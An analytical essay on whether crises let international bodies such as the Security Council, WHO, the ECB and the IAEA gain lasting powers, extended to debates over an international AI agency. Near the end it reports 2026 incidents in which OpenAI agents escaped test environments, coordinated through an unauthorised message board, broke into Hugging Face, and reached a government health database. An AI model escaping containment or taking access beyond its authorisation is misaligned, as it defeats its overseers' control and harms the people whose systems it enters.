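Officials seldom take such powers without the knowledge of the strongest governments. Kreuder-Sonnen argues that an authority leap needs at least the silent consent of the most powerful members, who could otherwise withhold money or refuse to recognise the decision. If he is right, the crisis premise needs amending, because in an emergency some governments often use the organisation to gain control over others.

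He expects the new powers to last more often than not. The rules for changing treaties already make repeal difficult, and the states that gain from the powers are usually the ones best able to block it. International law is also flexible enough that a breach can become the new rule if most states go along with it.

Some emergency powers have shrunk after a crisis. *International Organizations' Emergency Powers*, Kreuder-Sonnen's summary of his book in E-International Relations, offers an explanation. Those who gained from the powers argue that the danger still justifies them, while those who lost argue that they are disproportionate. Defenders are more convincing when the threat still looks serious and the measures seem to have worked, and opponents are more convincing when fear has faded or the measures violate individual rights. If opponents persuade the audience whose recognition the organisation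 depends on, it makes concessions, because it cannot easily keep a power that this audience thinks illegitimate.

Under this theory, whether powers gained in a crisis persist depends on the circumstances. This is somewhat easier to test than Higgs's appeal to public beliefs, because a researcher can record how many people a disease killed, or whether a measure affected individuals, before knowing how the argument ended. The researcher might still judge an argument credible because it won.

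### The Security Council after 2001

On 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks on New York and Washington, the UN Security Council adopted resolution 1373 without public debate. The resolution required every state to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze suspects' assets and tighten border controls. The Council relied on its emergency powers under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which it had previously used for particular conflicts. This resolution named no country and had no end date, so it worked like a law for the whole world.

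Much of UN Security Council Resolution 1373 came from a 1999 treaty on terrorist financing that only a minority of states had ratified. The Council therefore bound all states to rules that most had not yet accepted. This fits the idea that international bodies gain power in crises, although the treaty was less than two years old and some governments may not have got round to ratifying it.

Several international lawyers concluded that the Council had exceeded its powers, while its permanent members maintained that the Charter allowed the resolution. Hardly any government objected. "Who would dare to say anything in that moment?" asked Andrés Franco, then Colombia's deputy ambassador to the UN.

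Some states resisted in 2004, when the Council prepared resolution 1540, which requires states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other private groups. Brazil, India, Pakistan and other mostly non-aligned countries argued that the Charter did not make the Council a legislature and that one body should not both write and enforce rules. Supporters dismissed such concerns as "legal niceties". The objectors won a few changes of wording. When the Council legislated again in 2014, on people who travel abroad to fight for terrorist groups, almost no one outside universities objected.

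*Emergency Politics After Globalization* (Heupel, Koenig-Archibugi and colleagues, 2021) offers a further explanation for this acceptance. The committee that oversees resolution 1540 put governments in touch with established organisations that could help them comply, and copied reporting procedures they already knew from other treaties. It also did not punish states that deliberately ignored the resolution. Some states had still not sent in their first report years after the six-month deadline. Many governments may have stopped objecting because they could comply with little effort. If so, the lasting gain in international authority was smaller than the legal text suggests.

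The Council has also used the power sparingly. By 2021 it had passed general legislation on only three subjects, along with some follow-up resolutions. Heupel describes the power as a reservoir that the permanent members can draw on when their interests coincide.

Resolution 1373 burdened some countries more than others. The United States had drafted most of the resolution from its own counter-terrorism law, so it had little to change at home. According to Kreuder-Sonnen, the worst effects were in smaller developing countries whose governments used the new obligations to suppress their opponents. A libertarian has good reason to object to this, but national officials carried out the suppression.

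### The blacklists and the Kadi judgments

The Council was less successful in defending its blacklists. It first imposed sanctions on the Taliban in 1999, and after the 2001 attacks it greatly expanded its list of people and groups it linked to terrorism. A committee of Council members could add a name at a government's request, and every state then had to freeze that person's assets and stop them from travelling. The person had no right to see the evidence and no independent body to appeal to. In 2009 a Canadian judge compared the system to Kafka's *The Trial*.

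In October 2001 the UN Security Council put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman with assets in Europe, on its sanctions list. He could not sue the Council, so he challenged the European regulation that carried out its decision. In 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the regulation as it applied to him, because nobody had given him a hearing or a way to contest the evidence. The court could not strike down the UN listing itself, but if European governments could not lawfully freeze assets at the Council's direction, the sanctions would fail in one of the places where they mattered most.

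The Council responded in December 2009 by creating an ombudsperson, an independent official who reviews requests from people who want to be taken off the list. Since 2011, the ombudsperson's recommendation to remove a name has taken effect unless every member of the committee rejects it or one of them refers the case to the full Council. The committee removed Kadi in 2012. These changes limited the Council's power to list people but did not end it, and the ombudsperson deals only with the list for al-Qaeda and Islamic State.

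Comparing the blacklists with the anti-terrorism laws is the best test of Kreuder-Sonnen's theory. Both powers belonged to the same body and grew out of the same emergency, and the United States and most other permanent members wanted to keep both. The strength of their backers therefore cannot explain why only the blacklisting power shrank. Kreuder-Sonnen argues that the laws mainly restricted governments, whereas the blacklists took away the basic rights of specific individuals. The dispute over the blacklists also peaked between 2006 and 2012, when fear of terrorism had declined.

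A simpler explanation is that Kadi could go to court, while Brazil and Pakistan had no comparable court that could annul resolution 1540, however good their arguments were. Campaigners, sympathetic governments and the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly had all criticised the blacklists, but the Security Council made its larger concessions after the judges ruled. Public persuasion and legal pressure probably reinforced each other, and two cases are too few to separate their effects.

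### Health emergencies before Covid

The World Health Organization (WHO) provides the clearest example of officials acting on their own. Under its 1969 rules, it dealt with a short list of diseases and could publish only information the affected country had approved. In late 2002 a new form of pneumonia, SARS, appeared in China, whose authorities at first denied the outbreak. SARS eventually infected 8,096 people and killed 774.

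Gro Harlem Brundtland, WHO's director-general, publicly criticised China for withholding information about SARS. In April 2003 WHO advised travellers to postpone visits to Hong Kong and neighbouring Guangdong, and later to other places, including parts of Canada. No member state had authorised such warnings, and the governments concerned protested. *The World Health Organization's Emergency Powers* (Eccleston-Turner and Villarreal, 2022) traces an implied legal basis for them to WHO's constitution, which makes it the "directing and co-ordinating authority on international health work". But the constitution also makes emergency aid conditional on governments requesting or accepting it.

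WHO's warnings were only advice, but they had considerable influence. The *Washington Post* wrote that WHO "gave orders that no one wanted to be the first to disobey", and Canada and China hurried to meet its criteria for lifting them.

In 2005 member states wrote many of these powers into new International Health Regulations, which took effect in 2007. The director-general may now declare a public health emergency of international concern, even if the country where it began objects, and may recommend measures to other countries. WHO can also act on reports from sources other than governments. WHO thus kept many of the powers it had gained during the crisis, but governments agreed to this openly after seeing how it used them.

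States had discussed such a reform since the mid-1990s without agreeing, which seems to confirm that they would have refused the powers in calmer times. *WHO decides on the exception?* (Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen, 2014) attributes the delay partly to the difficulty of writing rules for diseases nobody had yet seen. SARS frightened governments, but it also gave negotiators an example to work from, which the critics' theory does not account for.

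WHO first used its power to declare an emergency in April 2009, over swine flu, a new strain of influenza. In May it removed from its website a statement that a pandemic causes "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". In June it raised its alert to the highest level and declared a pandemic. Its emergency committee met in secret, and WHO did not disclose most of the members' names.

WHO's advice was not binding, but its pandemic alert had legal effects because of contracts governments had signed earlier. Some 22 European governments had agreed to buy vaccine if WHO declared a pandemic, and the declaration directly triggered 11 of these agreements. The disease turned out to be about as severe as ordinary seasonal flu, and governments were left with large unused stocks.

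Journalists then found that several committee members had ties to drug companies. The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly held a public inquiry and published a harsh report. WHO's own reviewers found no direct evidence that industry had influenced its decisions, but they criticised its secrecy and its handling of conflicts of interest. Kreuder-Sonnen and Hanrieder (2014) report in *The WHO's new emergency powers* that by the 2014 Ebola outbreak, WHO was publishing committee members' names along with their advice. WHO's 2013 influenza guidance also stopped tying its advice to countries to the global alert level.

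Kreuder-Sonnen counts this as a rollback, which fits his theory because the threat had looked mild and the response expensive. The rollback was modest, since the director-general kept the power to declare emergencies and choose the committee. Governments and reviewers changed how WHO used that power, which may have been what most needed changing.

Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen also warned of an "emergency trap", in which a body with the power to declare emergencies has an incentive to find more of them. WHO's later conduct gives this limited support. It declared eight emergencies between 2009 and 2024, but none over MERS, a dangerous coronavirus that spread from the Middle East. During the Ebola outbreak in West Africa, which eventually killed more than 11,000 people, senior officials delayed a declaration until August 2014. Leaked emails showed that they regarded it as "a last resort" that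 might offend the countries concerned.

Kreuder-Sonnen later called WHO's response to Ebola a fiasco and contrasted it with the agency's boldness over SARS. It is hard to know whether the criticism over swine flu had made officials too cautious. If it had, the rollback did harm that doesn't show up in a count of the powers surrendered.

### What Covid changed

WHO declared Covid-19 an emergency in January 2020, but governments closed borders, imposed lockdowns and ordered vaccinations under their own laws, and many restricted travel against WHO's advice. A simple version of the premise that crises expand international authority would predict a larger gain for WHO than after SARS, because Covid-19 was a far larger emergency, with more than seven million deaths reported to WHO. In April 2021 WHO did use its emergency recommendations to call for tighter regulation of live animal markets, a long-term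 matter well beyond the immediate outbreak. Eccleston-Turner and Villarreal treat this as an implied extension of its powers, though no country had to comply.

WHO members amended the health regulations in June 2024, adding a higher level of alert, called a "pandemic emergency", and a committee of member states to help countries carry out the rules. Some governments had wanted to delete the word "non-binding" from the definition of WHO's recommendations, but the final text kept it. The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025, and they took effect that September for most members that had not objected.

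The World Health Assembly, made up of WHO's member states, adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. WHO describes it as a legally binding treaty. Under its unusually direct sovereignty clause, nothing in the agreement lets WHO's staff change a country's laws or order it to ban travellers, require vaccination or impose a lockdown. Critics had described the treaty as a takeover by unelected officials, and the clause was a response to them. The critics' fears may have been partly unfounded, though their pressure may also have contributed to the clause.

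The WHO Pandemic Agreement is not yet in force. Governments cannot sign it until they finish an annex on sharing samples of dangerous viruses and bacteria, and the vaccines and drugs that companies develop from them. In May 2026 they gave themselves another year to finish it (Buder, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, 2026). African governments and the European Union had competing plans for the sharing system, and members disagreed about how much of the companies' contracts the annex should fix in advance. In November they recommitted to finishing by May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). The agreement will then need 60 ratifications to take effect.

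WHO also lost its largest contributor. In January 2025, President Trump ordered the United States to leave, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. WHO cut its core budget for 2026 and 2027 by 21 per cent, from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, and merged its 76 headquarters departments into 34, according to 林 (2026), in *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票*. It had 9,401 employees at the start of 2025 and lost 2,371 of them through layoffs and voluntary departures. China now pays the most in membership dues, but The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026) found that its voluntary donations remained low in 2025.

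Washington complained that WHO was too slow as well as too strong. Jim O'Neill, the deputy health secretary, accused it of ignoring a warning from Taiwan in late 2019 and so missing the chance to act early. The US withdrawal left WHO's legal emergency powers in place but took away much of the money and staff it needs to use them. WHO gained a new alert level and an unfinished treaty from COVID-19, the largest health emergency in a century, but it had gained most of its present powers after the smaller SARS outbreak of 2003.

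### The European Central Bank in the euro crisis

The ECB comes closer to the critics' description than WHO or the Security Council does. Its leaders are appointed experts, EU treaties protect them from political instructions, and their decisions can determine whether a government can pay its bills. Before the crisis, its narrow task was to keep prices stable in the countries that use the euro.

From 2010 investors feared that Greece and then other countries would default, and some expected the currency to break up. EU treaties forbid the ECB to lend to governments or buy bonds directly from them. It bought bonds from investors instead, about €220 billion in its first programme. In July 2012 its president, Mario Draghi, promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. The ECB then offered to buy potentially unlimited amounts of a country's bonds if its government accepted a reform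 programme. Borrowing costs fell sharply, although the ECB never bought a bond under that offer.

Help came with conditions. In August 2011 the ECB wrote to Italy's prime minister asking for changes to pensions and labour law, subjects the EU treaties leave largely to national governments. It also joined the European Commission and the IMF in the Troika, which negotiated and supervised the loan programmes for Greece, Ireland and Portugal. Greek voters rejected the creditors' terms in a 2015 referendum, but weeks later their government accepted a new loan and agreed to clear relevant laws with the lenders before adopting them.

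Opposition came from the left in the borrowing countries and from the right in the lending ones. Germany's central bank also objected to the ECB's bond purchases. Thomas Pringle, an Irish member of parliament, challenged the permanent rescue fund governments had set up in 2012, and others challenged the bond purchases, but the European Court of Justice upheld both. Kreuder-Sonnen thinks the judges in Pringle's case deferred to the governments because the crisis was still going on. If so, the court did much less to restrain European institutions than it had done to restrain the Security Council.

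Germany's constitutional court was less deferential. In May 2020 it ruled that the ECB had not shown that a later, much larger purchase programme was proportionate. The ECB supplied documents explaining its reasoning, the German parliament declared itself satisfied, and the purchases continued. Opponents had persuaded a powerful court that the measure might be disproportionate but gained little more than an explanation, which is a difficulty for Kreuder-Sonnen's theory. He could reply that the programme was popular with governments and did not take away anyone's right to a hearing.

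The ECB has kept its power to buy bonds. It bought far more during the pandemic, and in 2022 it created another tool for countries whose borrowing costs rise without good reason. The rescue fund is also permanent, and the EU treaties now require strict conditions for its loans. But the controls over Greece did not last. The last loan programme ended in August 2018, although Kreuder-Sonnen wrote in 2019 that the Troika still held a veto over Greek legislation. The closer monitoring that replaced the programme ended in 2022.

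Whether officials escaped democratic control is harder to say. Mathias Koenig-Archibugi, a contributor to the collection by Heupel and colleagues, points out that most governments acted much as their voters wished. In early 2012, 61 per cent of Germans opposed payments to rescue indebted EU countries and 28 per cent supported them. When Greece's finance minister cited his mandate from Greek voters, his German counterpart replied that he had a mandate too. A study of 24 countries found that governments took a harder line where more of the public favoured spending cuts.

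On this account, voters in the lending countries had plenty of influence and voters in the borrowing countries had very little. Kreuder-Sonnen and his co-author Jonathan White answer that democracy takes more than matching opinion polls, because people also need the chance to debate a policy and organise against it. Both lending and borrowing governments supported the ECB's offer to buy bonds, and Kreuder-Sonnen suggests that the lenders wanted to pass some of the blame to an unelected institution. Vaubel described the same motive, which implies that governments shared in whatever the officials gained.

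### Nuclear energy, from Baruch to Iraq

The boldest proposal for a supranational authority was a plan to control nuclear energy, which was never adopted. The American representative Bernard Baruch presented it to the UN Atomic Energy Commission in June 1946, ten months after the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. A new international authority would have owned or managed every dangerous nuclear activity, beginning with uranium mining, and would have licensed and inspected the rest. No permanent member of the Security Council could have vetoed the punishment of a country that broke the rules.

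The United States offered to give up its bombs, but only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, refused to give up its veto and distrusted a system in which it expected Western countries to hold the majority. In December 1946 the commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further without Soviet agreement, and in 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

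Fear alone was therefore not enough to create the authority. People had seen two cities destroyed, and the only nuclear power was making the proposal, though historians disagree about whether Washington expected Moscow to accept. The case supports Kreuder-Sonnen's view that the most powerful states have to consent. But critics could point out that the Security Council, WHO and the ECB already existed when their emergencies began and could act through their own procedures, whereas Baruch's authority needed a new treaty. A modest organisation that exists before a crisis may be more likely to gain power from it than an ambitious one that has only been proposed.

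The body that emerged was much weaker. President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1953, and it began work in 1957, both promoting civilian nuclear power and inspecting it. At first it could inspect only projects that it had helped or that governments placed under its supervision. Its work grew most under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which countries without nuclear weapons agreed to let it check all their nuclear material. Governments had worried for years about the spread of the bomb, but no sudden emergency forced the treaty on them. The treaty counts against the crisis premise, because states granted a considerable power after long negotiation.

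Iraq exposed the limits of that power. It had joined the treaty, and the IAEA regularly inspected its declared nuclear material. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered it to open any site to inspectors, who uncovered a large secret uranium enrichment programme. Some of the work had taken place at a complex the IAEA was already visiting, in buildings its inspectors had no routine right to enter.

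After the discovery, inspectors gained two kinds of power. In Iraq, they had the right to go almost anywhere, because the Security Council had imposed this access on a defeated country. Iraq obstructed them for years, and the Council formally ended their special mandate in 2007. For other countries, the IAEA drew up a model agreement in 1997, the Additional Protocol. A government that accepts it must report more of its activities and let inspectors visit more places, often with a day's notice, and take samples that can reveal undeclared work.

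More than 140 countries have brought such a protocol into force, though none is required to. Brazil and Argentina have declined, and Iran, which had applied its protocol without ratifying it, stopped in 2021. After 1991, the IAEA claimed one stronger right, to demand special inspections under its existing agreements. When it demanded one in North Korea in 1993, the government refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

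Inspection powers that states consented to therefore grew and stayed in place, while compulsory inspection lapsed. In nuclear safety, a separate part of the IAEA's work, states have consented to less. After the accident at Fukushima in Japan in 2011, some governments wanted compulsory international reviews of power stations. Members settled for voluntary reviews, and in 2015 they declined to amend the main safety treaty.

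### Ratchets, rollbacks and crises that created nothing

The table separates powers that a body took from those that someone only proposed. Several crises appear twice because different powers had different fates.

| Crisis | Body | Power taken or proposed | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hiroshima and Nagasaki, 1945 | Baruch's proposed authority | Ownership and inspection of nuclear activities | Created nothing |
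| Iraq's secret programme, 1991 | IAEA | Access to any site in Iraq | Rollback: mandate ended in 2007 |
| Iraq's secret programme, 1991 | IAEA | Wider inspections elsewhere | Ratchet, but only in states that accept them |
| Attacks of September 2001 | Security Council | Laws for all states | Ratchet, used sparingly |
| Attacks of September 2001 | Security Council | Blacklists without a hearing | Partial rollback after court rulings |
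| SARS, 2003 | WHO | Travel warnings and public criticism of members | Ratchet: much of it became law in 2005 |
| Swine flu, 2009 | WHO | Pandemic alert decided in secret | Partial rollback: more openness, same power to declare |
| Euro crisis, from 2010 | ECB | Purchases of government bonds | Ratchet |
| Euro crisis, from 2010 | The Troika | Control of budgets and laws in borrowing states | Mixed: programmes ended, the conditional rescue fund stayed |
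| Fukushima, 2011 | IAEA | Compulsory safety reviews (proposed) | Created nothing compulsory |
| Covid-19, 2020 | WHO | Binding recommendations (proposed) | Rejected; small additions to the rules |

The rows in the table can't be used to estimate how often crises enlarge international bodies. Kreuder-Sonnen chose the Security Council, WHO and the EU because each had taken emergency powers, and he wanted to establish that such episodes occur in very different organisations. He acknowledged that this selection "strongly limits" what he could infer about when they occur. The cases can still show what international bodies do with emergency powers once they have them.

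The missing cases are mostly crises in which little happened, and few scholars write books about those. Kreuder-Sonnen and White themselves note that the European migration crisis of 2015 and the first months of Covid weakened international cooperation. During the migration crisis, EU governments outvoted four members and ordered the relocation of 120,000 asylum seekers. This was a bold use of pooled authority, but several countries refused to take part, and the scheme expired after two years with most of the places unfilled. Including this case would add another rollback to the table.

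Short-lived emergency bodies are also easy to overlook. In September 2014 the UN set up a special mission to coordinate the response to Ebola in West Africa, and it closed the mission the following July. The mission had no authority over governments, so it offers little evidence about supranational power, but it does count against any public-choice argument that assumes every office will resist closing.

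A few cases can still refute a universal claim. The blacklists show that international bodies sometimes give back emergency powers, and SARS shows that they sometimes keep them. Comparing cases within a single organisation can reveal a little more, because its members, staff and voting rules stay roughly the same. WHO kept its SARS powers after a deadly disease and an apparent success, and accepted restrictions after a mild disease and an expensive mistake. The proportionality theory predicts this pattern, but it is partly based on these cases, so it needs to be tested on new ones.

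### Whether states or officials gained

SARS is the only one of these cases in which a secretariat seems to have expanded its own powers without a government's backing. Kreuder-Sonnen found no sign that any member state helped design WHO's response. Even then, WHO was helping most of its powerful members at the expense of China and Canada, and its actions against those two were limited to criticism and advice. He thinks WHO officials acted on their own ideas about protecting health, which is closer to Barnett and Finnemore's account than to a theory that officials seek higher salaries and bigger budgets.

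At the Security Council, governments took the powers, and the permanent members gained most. In the euro crisis, appointed officials gained a great deal of power, but the lending governments, led by Germany, had asked the Troika to impose the conditions and supported the ECB's purchases. The IAEA's inspectors gained access to more places in the 1990s because the United States and its allies wanted them to have it. As the agency's work grew, member states held its regular budget roughly constant after inflation.

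This pattern weakens the critics' theory of motive more than their concern about the outcome. A small country that must rewrite its criminal law, or a Greek pensioner whose income falls, has little reason to care whether an ambitious official or a powerful government was behind the order. The origin does matter for prevention. No secretariat wrote resolution 1373, so rules that constrain secretariats would not have stopped it.

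An AI body that gained emergency powers with the consent of the United States and China would probably use them mainly on other countries. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty already works this way. It requires inspections in countries without nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers choose which of their civilian sites, if any, to offer for inspection.

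## Alarm about AI and who gains from it

The Security Council and the World Health Organization took new powers after attacks or outbreaks had killed people. Alarm about AI mostly concerns harm that has not happened yet. Outsiders can't easily check such warnings, so critics often ask what the people issuing them stand to gain. The concern that AI governance bodies could become technocratic authorities starts from one answer, that experts, officials and company heads are turning fear of AI into international power.

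### Experts who forecast doom

The bluntest version of this charge appears in *An international AI regulatory agency would threaten free speech, politicize AI*, which the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, published in reply to Marcus and Reuel's proposal for an International Agency for AI. It mentions a *Wall Street Journal* article that its author wrote with the economist Abigail Devereaux. Wichita State University's *Devereaux co-authors article in Wall Street Journal* (2022) names her co-author as Roger Koppl, a professor of finance at Syracuse University. Koppl also wrote *Expert Failure* (2018), which assumes that experts respond to incentives as other people do. He is therefore one of the few scholars close to public choice who have written specifically about an international AI body.

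Koppl accuses Marcus and Reuel of following an old formula for gaining expert power. He says they begin with frightening possibilities, such as AI that helps someone design a deadly toxin, leave out what AI already does for medicine and research, and then propose an agency in which experts would have a leading part. Koppl takes the pattern from the sociologists Peter Berger and Thomas Luckmann, who wrote in 1966 that experts intimidate the public with images of the "physical doom" awaiting anyone who ignores their advice. He saw the same pattern during the Covid-19 pandemic, and he expects experts with power to abuse it sooner or later.

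Koppl's most original point is that such an agency would make censorship easier for national rulers, even if it had no formal power over speech. Marcus and Reuel suggested that it might bring experts together to tackle misinformation and consider how to penalise people who spread it widely. Koppl accepts that governments, not the agency, would impose any penalties. But a president who wanted to silence an opponent could then say that an independent international body had found the opponent's statements false. Vaubel thought governments used the IMF in much the same way when they wanted to cut spending.

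This is a strong objection to a body that judges whether political statements are true, because governments have an obvious use for its verdicts, but a weaker one to a body that measures whether an AI model can help someone make a toxin. Koppl calls the IAEA and the International Civil Aviation Organization poor precedents for AI partly because their goals are finite, familiar and measurable. This suggests that an AI agency with a few measurable tasks should worry him less, though he does not say so.

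Koppl also argues that the millions of people who use AI could never sign an agreement or submit to inspection. But airline passengers never signed the civil aviation treaty either. Governments signed it and then regulated the airlines, and an AI agency could similarly deal with the few developers of the largest models. An agency that wanted to control every use of AI would have to watch the users, as Koppl fears.

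The formula he describes fits true warnings as well as false ones. An engineer who says a bridge may collapse and offers to inspect it is also predicting disaster and proposing herself as the remedy. Her stake in the work is a good reason to get a second opinion, but it doesn't show whether the bridge is sound. Koppl's main example of expert power, the Disinformation Governance Board, was also short-lived. The Biden administration announced it in 2022 and disbanded it within months, after a heated public argument.

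### Thierer's two questions

Adam Thierer wrote *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023) for R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington. The study focuses more on whether global control could work than on experts' motives. Thierer concludes that proposals for a global AI regulator are "both unwise and unlikely to work".

Thierer thinks some people exaggerate the danger. He borrows the term "threat inflation" from the political scientists Jane Cramer and Trevor Thrall, who used it in a book about American foreign policy after the attacks of September 2001. It means stirring up more concern about a threat than a disinterested analysis would justify. His example is the critic who calls social media an "existential" threat, a word he would keep for dangers to humanity's survival. Inflated language can draw money and attention away from worse problems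 and make people stop listening to warnings that deserve a hearing.

Thierer calls the risks of autonomous weapons "tangible, irreversible and catastrophic" and accepts that they may call for some precautionary regulation. But he complains that campaigners seldom define a risk precisely enough for anyone to regulate it, and he expects governments to disagree about which harms matter most. The concept of threat inflation is also difficult to apply to advanced AI. It requires a disinterested analysis for comparison, which is hard to find because many of the people who know most about advanced AI work for its developers or campaign about its dangers.

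Thierer puts two questions to anyone who proposes global controls. He first asks how practical they are, and he gives three reasons for doubt.

Governments want more AI. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. On the same day the British government published an AI policy intended "to turbocharge growth", and it had recently promised £900 million for computing. The United States had allocated $1.7 billion to AI research and development in the 2022 fiscal year, not counting secret programmes.

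Some governments also refuse to sign arms treaties, or sign them and then break them. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention against biological weapons but secretly developed them on a huge scale. More than 30 countries, including the United States, China, Russia and India, stayed out of the 1997 treaty banning landmines.

Finally, software is harder to track than weapons. In early 2023 the IAEA reported that about 2.5 tons of natural uranium had gone missing from a site in Libya. Thierer argues that if inspectors can lose track of drums of uranium, they will do no better with computer code.

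These examples show that arms control is imperfect, but not that it's useless. Most countries did join the landmine treaty, and it was the IAEA that noticed the missing uranium. Thierer himself reports that the world had more than 63,000 nuclear weapons in the 1980s and fewer than 14,000 by the time he wrote. He gives international efforts some of the credit, but says nobody can separate their effect from that of the enormous cost of building bombs. He thought cost would not hold back AI in the same way. That is true of copying a finished model, but much less true of training the most advanced ones, which takes very large data centres.

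Thierer's second question is whether efforts to control AI could create different and even bigger dangers. A ban could prevent discoveries that would have saved lives. It could also replace one danger with another, which he calls "risk substitution", by exposing a country that obeyed the ban to an enemy that did not. Enforcement might require watching laboratories everywhere.

Thierer also worries about what governments do when they cannot agree. Around 2010 a computer virus called Stuxnet damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant. Security experts almost universally attribute it to a state, and most suspect the United States and Israel. Thierer thinks the two governments probably acted in secret because they could not have won enough support at the UN, and he fears that Stuxnet could become a model for attacks on other countries' AI programmes. A defender of international bodies could cite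 the same example, since it shows powerful states resorting to sabotage when no accepted authority could act.

Very little of this depends on officials being self-interested. Thierer supports the premise that an international regulator would be worse than the alternatives, and he prefers continuous dialogue and voluntary standards. But he predicted that governments were unlikely to create strict global laws or a powerful regulator for AI. If he is right, a supranational technocracy is a remote danger, and the more realistic worry is the harm that failed attempts at control might do.

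### Bootleggers and Baptists

Company heads who ask for regulation invite a different suspicion. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle, then at the US Federal Trade Commission, described an alliance he called "bootleggers and Baptists". Some American states banned Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, welcomed them because legal shops had to close for the day. The two groups didn't need to meet, and politicians could please both by quoting the Baptists in public.

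Yandle's model also predicts that the people with money at stake can often choose a rule's method, because the moral campaigners care most about its aim. In 1977 Congress in effect required new coal-fired power stations to install equipment that removes sulphur from smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. Environmentalists got a strict-sounding law, and mines that produced high-sulphur coal kept their customers.

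The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the model to AI in a 2023 essay. The Baptists are people who sincerely fear the technology, and the bootleggers are company heads who would profit if regulation kept out start-ups and free, open models. The mechanism is plausible because many compliance costs do not depend on a company's size. Suppose every developer must spend $20 million a year on safety tests. That is 0.2 per cent of sales for a company with sales of $10 billion, but half of sales for a start-up with $40 million. However, Andreessen's firm invests in start-ups, so anyone who distrusts arguments because of who gains from them should be equally wary of his.

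Sam Altman of OpenAI is the person most often suspected of gaining from alarm about AI. Thierer notes that Altman was already saying in March 2023 that the world probably needed a global regulatory body for AI. OpenAI was then ahead of its rivals, and a company benefits most from a rule that slows newcomers when it is in the lead.

Two facts from the same year fit the model badly. When OpenAI's leaders proposed an international inspectorate that May, they wanted to exempt companies and open-source projects whose models fell below a high capability threshold. That would have spared most of the start-ups that a bootlegger would want to burden. In June, *Time* magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials to weaken parts of the AI Act. A company that wanted costly rules to keep out competitors would have had reason to welcome a strict law.

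A less flattering explanation for both facts is that a company may prefer a distant global regulator, which might never exist, to a European one that can fine it. Asking for the global regulator is then good publicity and requires no sacrifice. This differs from Yandle's model, in which the bootleggers wanted the Sunday bans to pass. Critics of international bodies would also have less to fear, since a company that asks for a regulator without wanting one will not work hard to create it.

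### From the Hugging Face attack to the Security Council

Two incidents reported in 2026 gave people alarmed about AI and sceptics something new to argue about. In July a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, escaped from their test environments. They coordinated through an unauthorised message board and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to the Center on International Cooperation, Australia's prime minister disclosed a second case on 23 September, in which an OpenAI agent had gained access to a government database of health statistics.

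By then several heads of American AI companies had called for a coordinated slowdown. Xinhua reported that they were worried about self-improving AI and about losing control of it. UN Secretary-General Guterres named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, alongside the climate crisis and deepening inequality, and asked for a multilateral framework to manage its risks. A candidate for his job wanted governments to regulate AI much as they regulate nuclear weapons, according to Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026).

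A public-choice scholar would expect this from people who lead the UN or hope to. But governments were worried too. In that month's General Assembly debate, 128 of 194 speeches mentioned AI, up from only five speeches four years earlier.

On 23 September France, which held the presidency of the Security Council, convened ministers for the Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France argued that AI is a matter of international security because it makes dangerous expertise in chemistry, biology and hacking easier to obtain. The Council could invoke its emergency powers on those grounds, but this meeting was only a briefing.

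Four people from outside government spoke. The table takes their requests from Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). The last column is an inference from each organisation's position.

| Speaker | Main requests | How his organisation might gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel | A common definition of AI incidents, shared reporting of them, and agreements promoting AI that is safe by design | More evidence for the panel to assess |
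| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, fast reporting of incidents, secure channels for sharing weaknesses | One set of tests in place of many, which foreign rivals would also have to pass |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, ways for states to verify commitments, common tests, notification of serious incidents | The same |
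| Clément Delangue, Hugging Face | Compulsory sharing of full records of what AI agents do, and more use of open-source AI | More users for a platform that hosts open models |

Every speaker asked for something that might help his own organisation, so the possibility of gain is no guide to which of them was sincere. Delangue's requests would burden companies that keep their models secret, and his company depends on models that others share. As the victim of the July attack, he also had an ordinary reason to want stronger rules.

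Some of the requests would burden the companies that made them. Altman said no company should build a system without strong evidence that people can keep it safe, a condition that applies first to frontier companies such as his own. Fast reporting of incidents would have publicised the misconduct of OpenAI's own agents. The ban on biological weapons that Amodei requested would bring Anthropic no obvious commercial advantage. In Xinhua's summary, neither man requested a licensing scheme, the kind of rule most likely to keep out new companies.

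Neither of them asked for a body that could give orders to governments. Verification comes closest, because somebody would have to examine the models, but Amodei described it as a way for states to assess what they can do. If states examined the models themselves, they would gain the power rather than an international body.

### Governments that wanted more

Some governments went further than the companies. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Council that technology leaders were saying they could not prevent a disaster on their own. "We cannot ignore them because they are right," he said, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared the moment to the start of the atomic age.

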